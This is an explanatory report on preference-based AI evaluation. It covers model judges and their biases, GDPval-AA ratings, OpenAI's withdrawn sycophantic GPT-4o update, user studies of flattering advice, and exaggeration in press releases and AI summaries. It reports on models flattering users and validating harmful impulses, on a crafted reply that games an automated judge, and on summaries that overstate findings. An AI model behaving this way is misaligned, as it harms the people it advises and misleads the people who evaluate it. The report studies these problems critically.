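Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model or closely related ones. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about ten percentage points higher than human judges did, but Zheng and colleagues warned that they had too little data to be sure this was bias. In 2026, Artificial Analysis checked for self-preference in the three judges used in one of its legal tests and reported minimal bias. However, those judges mark work against pass-or-fail criteria, which leaves less room for favouritism than choosing the better of two documents.

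### AlpacaEval and the effect of length

Researchers at Stanford launched AlpacaEval in 2023 as a cheap way to rank chatbots. A model answered 805 questions and requests, and a version of GPT-4 compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Developers could get a single win rate in minutes.

Win rates rose with the length of the answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto (2024) told the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, to be either concise or wordy. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when wordy. A developer could therefore raise a model's win rate far more with one line of instructions than with most real improvements.

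Their correction is similar to Arena's style control. In outline, it predicts each verdict from three terms:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(difference in strength + length effect + question effect)

As before, σ turns any number into a probability. The length effect depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and it levels off so that very long answers don't dominate. The question effect accounts for models doing better on some questions than others. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length effect to zero and recalculate the win rate.

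Suppose a model is as strong as the baseline but writes longer answers, and the length effect is 0.6 (an invented figure). Ignoring the question effect, its raw win rate is σ(0.6), or about 65%. Its length-controlled win rate is σ(0), or 50%. In the real experiment, the correction narrowed the range of win rates across concise and wordy answers to 41.9% to 51.6%. It also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

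The correction accounted for length but not for other ways of influencing the judge. Later in 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues designed an irrelevant reply to mislead the judge, though a person would have rejected it at a glance. They reported in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a program giving this reply to every question achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

No real chatbot behaves like this, and the result doesn't mean that ordinary AlpacaEval scores were meaningless. It is compatible with the 0.98 correlation, which was found in models whose makers were mostly trying to build good chatbots. That correlation may not hold for a system built to get high scores from the judge.

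### GDPval without the professionals

GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs on GDPval's 220 public tasks, is a current example of model judging. The model under test works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, with web search and tools for running code. It has up to 250 turns to produce its files. Another AI model then compares those files with a different model's work on the same task.

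Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Only one judges each comparison. It receives the task and both sets of files, randomly labelled A and B, without the names of the models that made them. The firm first spreads the comparisons evenly across tasks, judges and opponents, then concentrates on pairs of models with similar ratings, where each verdict is more informative.

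These are the top entries from late November 2026 in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*:

| Model | Rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 | ±23 |

The nine-point gap between first and second place corresponds to an expected win rate of only 51% for the first-place model. The margin of error on that gap is about 36 points, so the order of the top three is unclear.

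Self-preference could also account for a gap this small. If one of the three judges favoured its own company's models by ten percentage points, those models' overall win rate would rise by about three points, or roughly 23 rating points in a close contest. But self-preference clearly doesn't determine the whole ranking. One of the judges is an OpenAI model, yet no OpenAI model is in the top 15. Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro have no judge from their own company. Separate ratings from each judge would be a better test of self-preference.

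#### What the ratings are relative to

Artificial Analysis now sets its scale by fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 is rated 266 points higher, which corresponds to a win rate of about 82% under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The firm's variant of that model allows for judges who sometimes choose the worse submission. If the judges were right nine times in ten (an invented figure), they would choose Claude about 76% of the time.

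In June 2026, the scale had a more ambitious reference point, human performance, which Artificial Analysis (2026) set at 1000 in version 2 of the test. Claude Fable 5 scored 1818, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1638 and GPT-5.5 scored 1531. Taken at face value, these scores mean that all three models were far better than professionals. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, GPT-5.5's 531-point lead means that its work should beat a professional's about 96% of the time.

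GPT-5.5 scored much lower on OpenAI's GDPval, at 84.9%, even with every tie counted as a win. That corresponds to a lead of at most 300 points, or a rating of at most 1300. The conditions differed, since Artificial Analysis supplied its own tools and may have used different settings. But model judges may also rate AI work more highly than professionals do, as GPT-4o did when it marked the Polish legal exam. The 1531 rating is therefore poor evidence of how far GPT-5.5 was ahead of people, even if the model's rank among other models was correct.

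A model's rating can also change without any change to the model. On the version 2 scale, Claude Fable 5 fell from 1818 at launch to about 1756 in July, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The same article lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 on an older scale that was still in use. GPT-5.5 was also rated higher on that scale, so Claude's lead over it was similar on both scales (121 and 107 points). Anyone quoting a GDPval-AA rating should give the version and date.

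#### From a fifth of the index to none

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines several tests into one score. In June, GDPval-AA counted for 20% of the index, more than any other test. Artificial Analysis then named Claude Opus 4.8 the "most intelligent available model", with 56 points to GPT-5.5's 55.

The model judges' preferences accounted for that lead. According to systems-analysis.ru, the firm converted a GDPval-AA rating into an index component by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Claude's 107-point advantage was therefore worth 107/2,000 × 20, or about 1.1 index points. Without GDPval-AA, the two models would have been roughly level. Readers who saw only the phrase "most intelligent" could not know that it depended on which files other AI models preferred.

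In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of the index based on private test material to 40%, to make the index harder for companies to game. It removed the GDPval-AA test from the index in version 5.0 but still publishes the results separately.

Model judges still affect the index through AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 private tasks that counts for 15% of it. Each task is part of a simulated business project lasting several weeks. Judges first check the work against a list of pass-or-fail requirements, then compare its analysis and its presentation with those of another model's work. This is an improvement on a single overall preference, because a model can't earn credit for a missing requirement with good-looking slides. But the headline rating combines all three measures, so a model can still make up for some failed requirements with better presentation.

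#### Ethan Mollick's criticism

The best-known critic of GDPval-AA is Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies how people use AI at work. In April 2026, when a single Google model judged every comparison, he wrote on X that GDPval-AA was "not a good benchmark and needs to stop being reported". An AI-written article, gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (2026), reports that he praised Artificial Analysis for its transparency but argued that having Gemini 3.1 judge answers to public questions "tells us nothing".

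The June update replaced the single judge with a panel. Mollick still objected to the use of AI judges and public questions, and said it was unclear how the firm had established the human rating, according to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026). The firm later moved more of the index to private tests and stopped using human performance to set the GDPval-AA scale. These changes addressed some of his objections, though he may not have prompted them.

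The GPT-5.5 figures suggest that Mollick was right about the human baseline, and public questions do let companies practise. But "nothing" goes too far. On the older scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1769 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1753, well ahead of GPT-5 at 1294 and GPT-4o at 348. OpenAI's GDPval results follow broadly the same order. The test can usefully distinguish strong models from weak ones, though most people already know that GPT-5.5 is better than GPT-4o.

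Press reports have drawn conclusions from much smaller gaps. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA Benchmark Criticized* (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.7's 79-point lead over GPT-5.4 suggested "superior handling of complex, real-world scenarios". That lead, which predicts a 61% win rate, shows that Gemini usually picked Claude's files. This is some evidence of better work, but nobody had used those files in a real business.

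### OpenAI's automated grader

OpenAI built its own automated grader for GDPval's public tasks and described it as experimental. According to systems-analysis.ru, the grader agreed with human experts about 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other about 71% of the time.

The five-point gap between 71% and 66% agreement makes the grader look slightly better than it is, because the experts it is compared with also make mistakes. Suppose there are no ties, each task has a better answer that most experts would choose, and each expert independently chooses it with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 71% when p is about 82%. A grader that agrees with such experts 66% of the time must choose the better answer about 75% of the time. In this simplified model, the grader is wrong in about 25% of comparisons, while an expert is wrong in about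 18%.

That error rate is too high for checking a single document, but it may be adequate for comparing two models over thousands of documents, provided the errors don't favour either model.

### Testing model judges against an answer key

The strongest evidence for model judges comes from questions with known answers. In a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Remeli and Hardt ranked models on each of five established benchmarks in two ways. One ranking used accuracy against the answer key. For the other, a judge without the key compared pairs of answers, and the researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model to its choices.

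The benchmarks covered school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), difficult questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro), a mixture of reasoning tasks (BBH) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). The researchers removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers, whose style could then mislead the judge. The main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI.

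| Benchmark | Models ranked | Comparisons | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | about 30,000 | 4 of 66 (6%) |
| GSM8K | 27 | about 100,000 | 26 of 351 (7.4%) |
| BBH | 13 | about 115,000 | 6 of 78 (7.7%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | about 5,000 | 4 of 45 (8.9%) |
| SimpleQA | 11 | about 10,000 | 11 of 55 (20%) |

The abstract reports a Spearman correlation above 0.9 between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. With this judge, the correlation can be that high on only four benchmarks. On the fifth, SimpleQA, 11 of the 55 pairs are in the wrong order, so the correlation must be below 0.9. The result is still impressive, because the judge put more than 90% of pairs in the right order on the other four without seeing the answers.

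SimpleQA may be the most interesting case, because the judge, gpt-oss-20b, was so bad at it. It answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly, the lowest score of all the models. Yet its comparisons put 80% of the pairs of models in the right order. When it marked each answer as correct or incorrect instead, the share of pairs in the wrong order almost doubled, to 38.2%.

Comparing answers gave better rankings than marking them in three of the four cases with weak judges, but Google's gemma-3-27b-it did better by marking. The strongest judge, o3, also did slightly better by marking across the five benchmarks. Comparison is therefore most useful when the evaluator doesn't know whether the judge is good enough to mark the answers.

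Remeli and Hardt also adjusted the rankings for length, formatting and self-preference. The adjustments made little difference, which is good evidence that these biases didn't determine the order on these benchmarks, though the judges could still have been biased.

### How poor verdicts can produce a good ranking

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so there was no correct choice between them. The ranking could still be accurate because the judge's choices in these cases tend to cancel out if they don't favour either model.

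Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B 60%. When only one answer is right, the judge chooses it with probability q. Otherwise the judge picks at random. A's expected win rate is then:

win rate = 0.5 + (q − 0.5) × (0.70 − 0.60)

A judge that is right 90% of the time gives A a win rate of 54%, while one that is right only 60% of the time gives it 51%. With enough comparisons, both judges put A first. By Lee's formula, the more accurate judge needs about 1,600 decisive comparisons to detect the difference reliably, and the less accurate one needs about 26,300. Extra comparisons are cheap when the judge is a computer program.

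Systematic errors don't cancel out. Suppose the two models' mistakes are unrelated, so both are right or both are wrong on 54% of questions, and on those the judge chooses B 55% of the time because it favors B's style. This lowers A's win rate by 0.54 × 5, or 2.7 percentage points. With the good judge, A would still win 51.3% of comparisons. With the poor judge, A's win rate would fall from 51% to 48.3%, so the less accurate model would rank first, and more comparisons would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong order.

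In Remeli and Hardt's data, the judge's preferences happened to favour the better models. Comparisons where both answers were right or both were wrong were enough to put about 84% of pairs of models in the right order. One reason was a fault Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model repeats itself after finishing its answer. Less accurate models did this more often, and judges tended to prefer answers without it.

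To confirm that echo affected the verdicts, the researchers added repeated text to answers on BBH. When both answers were right or both wrong, the share of verdicts for answer A fell from 65% to 29% if A contained the repetition and rose to 81% if B did. When only one answer was right, the repetition had no clear effect. The judge therefore seems to have relied on presentation mainly when the answers didn't differ in correctness.

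### Questions without an answer key

These results may not carry over to tests such as GDPval-AA. Remeli and Hardt asked the judge which answer was more likely to be correct, not which one it preferred, so their results support using comparisons to estimate accuracy. A request for a marketing plan has no single correct response, so there may be no accuracy ranking to recover.

The models also differed widely in ability. The initial list ranged from Google's Gemma 3 1B to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers dropped models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. Putting closely matched models back into the GSM8K ranking had a limited effect. Still, a correlation across weak and strong models is weaker evidence about the order of the top three, which headlines usually report.

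Echo may also be a less useful clue among leading models, which rarely keep writing after an answer. If every model writes clean, well-organised prose, the judge has to rely on subtler features that may have nothing to do with accuracy. A company can also train its model to produce the features the judge scores highly. Remeli and Hardt didn't test this, and the conference summary of *Correct Looks Better* calls for more work to make judges hard to trick.

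A model judge's ranking, like one based on human votes, can't reveal when every model does badly, a situation Remeli and Hardt call "collective incompetence".

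## User approval and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Companies use people's approval to train models as well as to rank them. If people approve of the wrong things, the model learns to do more of them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, partly because users had liked it in a trial. Four days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become too sycophantic. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter users even when that is inaccurate or against their interests.

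OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. On May 2, OpenAI's much more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the updated model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### What changed in training

In the last stage of training, the model writes replies to prompts, and a set of reward signals scores them. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight of each shapes how the model behaves.

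The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-up rates one reply rather than comparing two, so it isn't strictly a preference metric. But like a vote, it doesn't record why the user liked the reply.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI thought the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift. Neither account reports a test that removed only the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem that data caused.

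An invented example shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user approval has 20%, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights shift to 60% and 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

### Why OpenAI released it

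The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, but none of the company's release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. These tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and how people use the model.

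Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI released the update despite their unease because its numbers were good, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B tests were a poor check on this change because the training and the tests both relied on users' approval. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will do better in a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved. The expert testers' impressions were vague, but they were evidence that didn't depend on users' approval.

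OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

### How users can prefer a model that serves them worse

Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot whether to go ahead with a plan, and 70 of the plans are good. A frank version of the chatbot approves 63 of the good plans and 6 of the bad ones, while an agreeable version approves 69 and 27.

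The two versions give the same verdict to 73 people. The other 27 hear "yes" only from the agreeable version. If all 27 prefer the "yes" and the other 73 choose at random, the agreeable version wins about 64% of comparisons.

If everyone follows the advice, then with the frank version 7 people drop a good plan and 6 carry out a bad one, for a total of 13 mistakes. With the agreeable version, 1 person drops a good plan and 27 carry out a bad one, for a total of 28. The agreeable version is more popular despite leading to more than twice as many mistakes, because people vote before they know how their plans will turn out.

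The agreeable version's approval is also less informative. Of the 69 plans the frank version approves, 63 (91%) are good. Of the 96 the agreeable version approves, 69 (72%) are good, barely more than the 70% a person could have assumed without asking. A user who knew this would learn to ignore the praise, but one who sees only their own conversation can't easily find out.

Training on these votes would push the model further towards agreeing with users. If a user plans to cut off a brother or confront a neighbour, the brother or neighbour may suffer much of the harm but cannot rate the answer.

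### Advice that tells people they are right

The best evidence that people like agreeable advice even when it may harm them comes from personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

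The paper's abstract reports that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, since it matches the average of the results on the three datasets (48, 51 and 47). A ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because they were selected so that the human rate was zero.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was either critical or about as sycophantic as leading commercial models. This table gives the effect of the sycophantic version on a seven-point scale.

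| Rating | First imagined dispute (804 people) | Second imagined dispute (801) | Real dispute (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more, and some described it as "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their view. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

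The abstract calls sycophantic models "preferred", but each participant used only one version, so nobody chose between the two. The margin of error in the real-dispute experiment implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the sycophantic group would give a higher rating than a random person from the critical group about 59% of the time. The same calculation gives 67% for feeling in the right, so the sycophantic advice changed people's view of the dispute more than their view of the chatbot.

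The second experiment also varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply. As with short stories, they rated it higher when they thought a person had written it. But sycophantic replies influenced them just as much under either label, so telling people that advice comes from an AI may not protect them from sycophancy.

The experiments had no neutral adviser, because participants tended to take neutral replies as support. The results could therefore be due as much to criticism making people more willing to apologise as to praise making them less willing. In the real disputes, nobody heard the other side, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined disputes are stronger evidence of harm, since other people had judged the user to be wrong. Participants also reported only what they intended to do after a single conversation.

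### Highly rated advice and unchanged donations

A better-rated adviser doesn't necessarily have more influence. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, gave participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Of the 572 people in the final sample, 423 made the decision and the others were advisers.

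People rated ChatGPT far above the human advisers. The table gives the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Rating of the adviser or advice | ChatGPT's lead (d) |
|---|---|
| Rational | 0.98 |
| Trustworthy | 0.92 |
| Convincing | 0.91 |
| High quality | 0.89 |
| Sycophantic | 0.63 |

These are large effects. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.98 means that a random person advised by ChatGPT would rate their adviser as more rational than a random person advised by a human would about 76% of the time. But the human advisers were participants with no special knowledge, and they wrote an average of 65 words per conversation to ChatGPT's 525, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer ChatGPT to a financial adviser or a thoughtful friend.

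Average donations were £25.80 after advice from ChatGPT, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. The paper's full title states that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, which slightly overstates the evidence. The results are compatible with ChatGPT's advice lowering donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice, or raising them by as much as £1. Maier and colleagues calculated that the data were only 2.4 times as likely if ChatGPT's advice had no effect as if it had one.

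The donations may have been similar partly because the two kinds of adviser recommended similar amounts. When they named a sum, ChatGPT suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisers £35.90. Yet when the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. It seems to have adjusted its advice to the person it was talking to, so a rater who approves of advice may partly be approving of their own opinion.

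### Confidence in wrong answers

A donation has no correct amount, so that experiment couldn't test whether people had followed bad advice. A July 2026 news report, *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026), seemed to show that people do follow bad advice. It described a study in which access to AI cut accuracy from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

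*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which the AI advice was wrong by design. The researchers wrote six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, because they expected an AI model called Step 3.5 Flash to invent the answers. In the first experiment, participants could question the model directly. In the other four, they saw wrong answers that the model had given earlier.

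We therefore can't tell from the study how AI affects accuracy in ordinary use. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5 and two other leading models, all three failed the hardest question but were often right on the rest. The news report also combined figures from different experiments. Its accuracy figures are averages over three experiments, and its confidence figures come from one of those three. Its other main figure, a fall from 44% to 3% in how often people answered "I don't know", comes from a fourth.

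Constantin's summary added that "monetary incentives barely helped". That was a fair description of their effect on people's willingness to admit ignorance, but when participants with AI advice gained or lost ten cents per answer, their accuracy rose from 10% to 17% in one experiment and from 7% to 14% in another.

The study still gives good evidence that people can feel confident in advice that has made them less accurate. Nobody asked the participants whether they liked the AI, but someone who is 76% confident in an answer has little reason to press thumbs-down. Some readers similarly trusted inaccurate medical replies.

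### The case for approval data

Users often know when an answer has failed. Someone whose spreadsheet formula returns an error can report it at once, and no company can write a test for every spreadsheet. OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its prepared tests missed the update's sycophancy, and users' responses after the full release helped expose it within two days.

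Approval data are more useful when someone reads the conversations behind them. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers searched conversations that users had shared by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They found ones in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic and used them to test new models. Rewarding a model for a thumbs-up on a flattering reply would teach it to flatter, but the same conversation can be used to test whether the next model is less sycophantic.

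Users may also dislike sycophancy once it becomes excessive. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, including investing, forecasting and sharing money. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot made 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. A version the researchers told to be more sycophantic was even more one-sided, and users rated it less useful and less enjoyable.

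Even the ordinary chatbot's slanted advice brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers slightly more accurate in tasks that had a correct one. This was probably because the chatbot also supplied useful facts and users allowed for some flattery. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that advice would drive the two groups apart.

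This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who compared praise with criticism, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. People may also be more open to correction about an investment than about a quarrel with their sister. The two studies together suggest that approval rises as a chatbot becomes more supportive, then falls when the support becomes too obvious. Training on approval would then avoid the most extreme flattery, but the level users like best could still be more than is good for them.

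### Asking later, or with more information

If the problem is that people vote too early, a company could ask them again later. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the example of the 100 plans, 21 people had bad plans that only the agreeable version approved. If at least 14 of them later changed their votes, that version would lose its lead.

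People might not recognize bad advice even in hindsight, because they have to notice that the plan failed and connect the failure to the advice. Sycophantic advice makes this harder because it can change how people judge their own conduct. If a chatbot persuades someone that a broken friendship was the friend's fault, that person may still be grateful for the advice a year later.

A company could avoid relying on users to make this connection by randomly assigning them to one version or the other for several months, then comparing how the two groups are doing. This is slower than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it requires asking people about their lives. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts don't show how people acted on Claude's guidance, and proposes follow-up interviews.

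An informed judgment is quicker to collect. Before voting, the user could see a fact-check, the strongest objection to the plan, or the other person's account of the dispute. This should work well for factual mistakes. In personal matters, the user's judgment would depend heavily on who chose the extra information, and a user might reasonably resent a chatbot that always argued the other side.

### Has sycophancy fallen?

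After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try updates early.

By August 2025, OpenAI was training against sycophancy by scoring replies for it and using the score as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The card doesn't give the underlying rates, so a 69% fall could be from 10% of replies to 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. The fixed test may also overstate the improvement if its scoring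 method was much the same as the one used in training.

In 2026, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. It wrote artificial relationship conversations to train its next models. In tests that picked up partway through conversations that had already gone wrong, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Another Claude model graded the tests, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

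Broader comparisons are less encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in sycophancy across 102 models from 17 companies, which is reassuring about the future but isn't evidence that sycophancy has fallen. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, measured average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0, so the newest generation had only returned to a level close to the oldest. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT-5.5 affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Many of the plans were reasonable, so affirming them wasn't always a fault.

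*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic under ordinary instructions. Telling them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made most of them colder towards users who deserved support, and about half of these new failures were severe. Of the sycophantic failures, 94% came after the model's first reply, which suggests that comparing single replies is a poor way to find them.

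## How a claim grows between the study, the headline and the summary

Preference results often reach the public as claims about skill, accuracy or jobs. Research on health news suggests that much of the exaggeration usually blamed on journalists starts in press releases that the scientists approved.

### Press releases and the news based on them

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles they described and with 668 news stories on the same research. It looked for more direct advice than the article gave, stronger claims about cause and effect, and conclusions about people that went further than the article's when the research was on animals or cells. For example, an article might report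 that people who drink wine have higher rates of a cancer, and a press officer might write that wine increases the risk.

| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories if the release exaggerated | Share of news stories if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from other research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

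These figures imply that about 70% of the news stories with exaggerated causal claims came from press releases that had already exaggerated.

The study found a correlation, so it doesn't prove that journalists copied the exaggerations. An excitingly written journal article could have misled the press officer and the journalist separately. But journalists rely heavily on press releases, so copying is the more likely explanation. Sumner and colleagues used the journal article as their standard without judging whether it was right. Some of the stronger wording may have been justified, and some of the journal articles may already have contained exaggerations.

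Exaggerating didn't clearly help universities get news coverage. News outlets covered 57% of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) then tested whether more careful press releases would lead to more careful news, and whether those releases would get less coverage. Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases, and the researchers randomly chose which edits to suggest for each. One edit matched the wording to the evidence, for example by changing "increases" to "may increase" when a study had found only a correlation. Another added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. Some releases got both edits, and a control group got a trivial one, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices could reject any suggestion.

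News outlets covered 55% of the releases assigned to the wording edit and 55% of the rest. The edit had little effect on news headlines, 56% of which matched the evidence with it and 52% without it, partly because press officers had become more careful on their own. Among releases about correlations, 76% of the final headlines were suitably cautious with the edit and 70% without it. The trial barely changed what journalists read, so the equal coverage is weaker evidence than it seems. The margin of error also allows for a fall in coverage from 55% to about 46%.

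The differences were larger when Adams and colleagues grouped the releases by their final wording. When a release's headline matched the evidence, 60% of the news headlines did too, compared with 32% when it didn't. Releases that explained whether the study could show cause and effect got more coverage (66% against 52%). The releases weren't randomly assigned to these groups, and stronger studies may attract both careful press officers and interested journalists. Still, neither study gives press officers a good reason to exaggerate. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found fewer overstated causal claims in press releases after the 2014 study, so many press officers may already have stopped.

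### How far this applies to news about AI

Both studies were about health news, and neither measured how often "preferred" becomes "more accurate". Nobody seems to have done a similar study of news about AI evaluations. Stanford's press release about the law professors fits the pattern, because its title already replaced "prefer" with "outperforms". But OpenAI's launch announcement for GDPval was more cautious than some of the headlines that followed.

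*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that companies now establish what their models can do mainly through press releases and blog posts, which highlight results on benchmarks the companies have selected. Journalists have no peer-reviewed article to check for many of these claims. News coverage also draws heavily on the industry. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a study of British coverage in which 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

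Claims can even grow within a paper. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an AI model rate how strongly researchers stated their main result in different parts of their articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), a review of 347 papers, found that researchers often claimed their system outperformed others based on a higher average score, without checking whether the difference could be due to chance.

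### AI-written summaries of research

Many people now read an AI summary instead of the paper, and the summary may also overstate the claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, had ten models summarise 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals. Some of the models also summarised 100 full medical articles, bringing the total to 4,900 summaries.

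A conclusion counted as broad if it described a whole group without saying how many of its members the result covered, put a past finding in the present tense, or recommended an action. In one trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients and left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

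The table gives the share of texts with a broad conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts and the models' summaries of them.

| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

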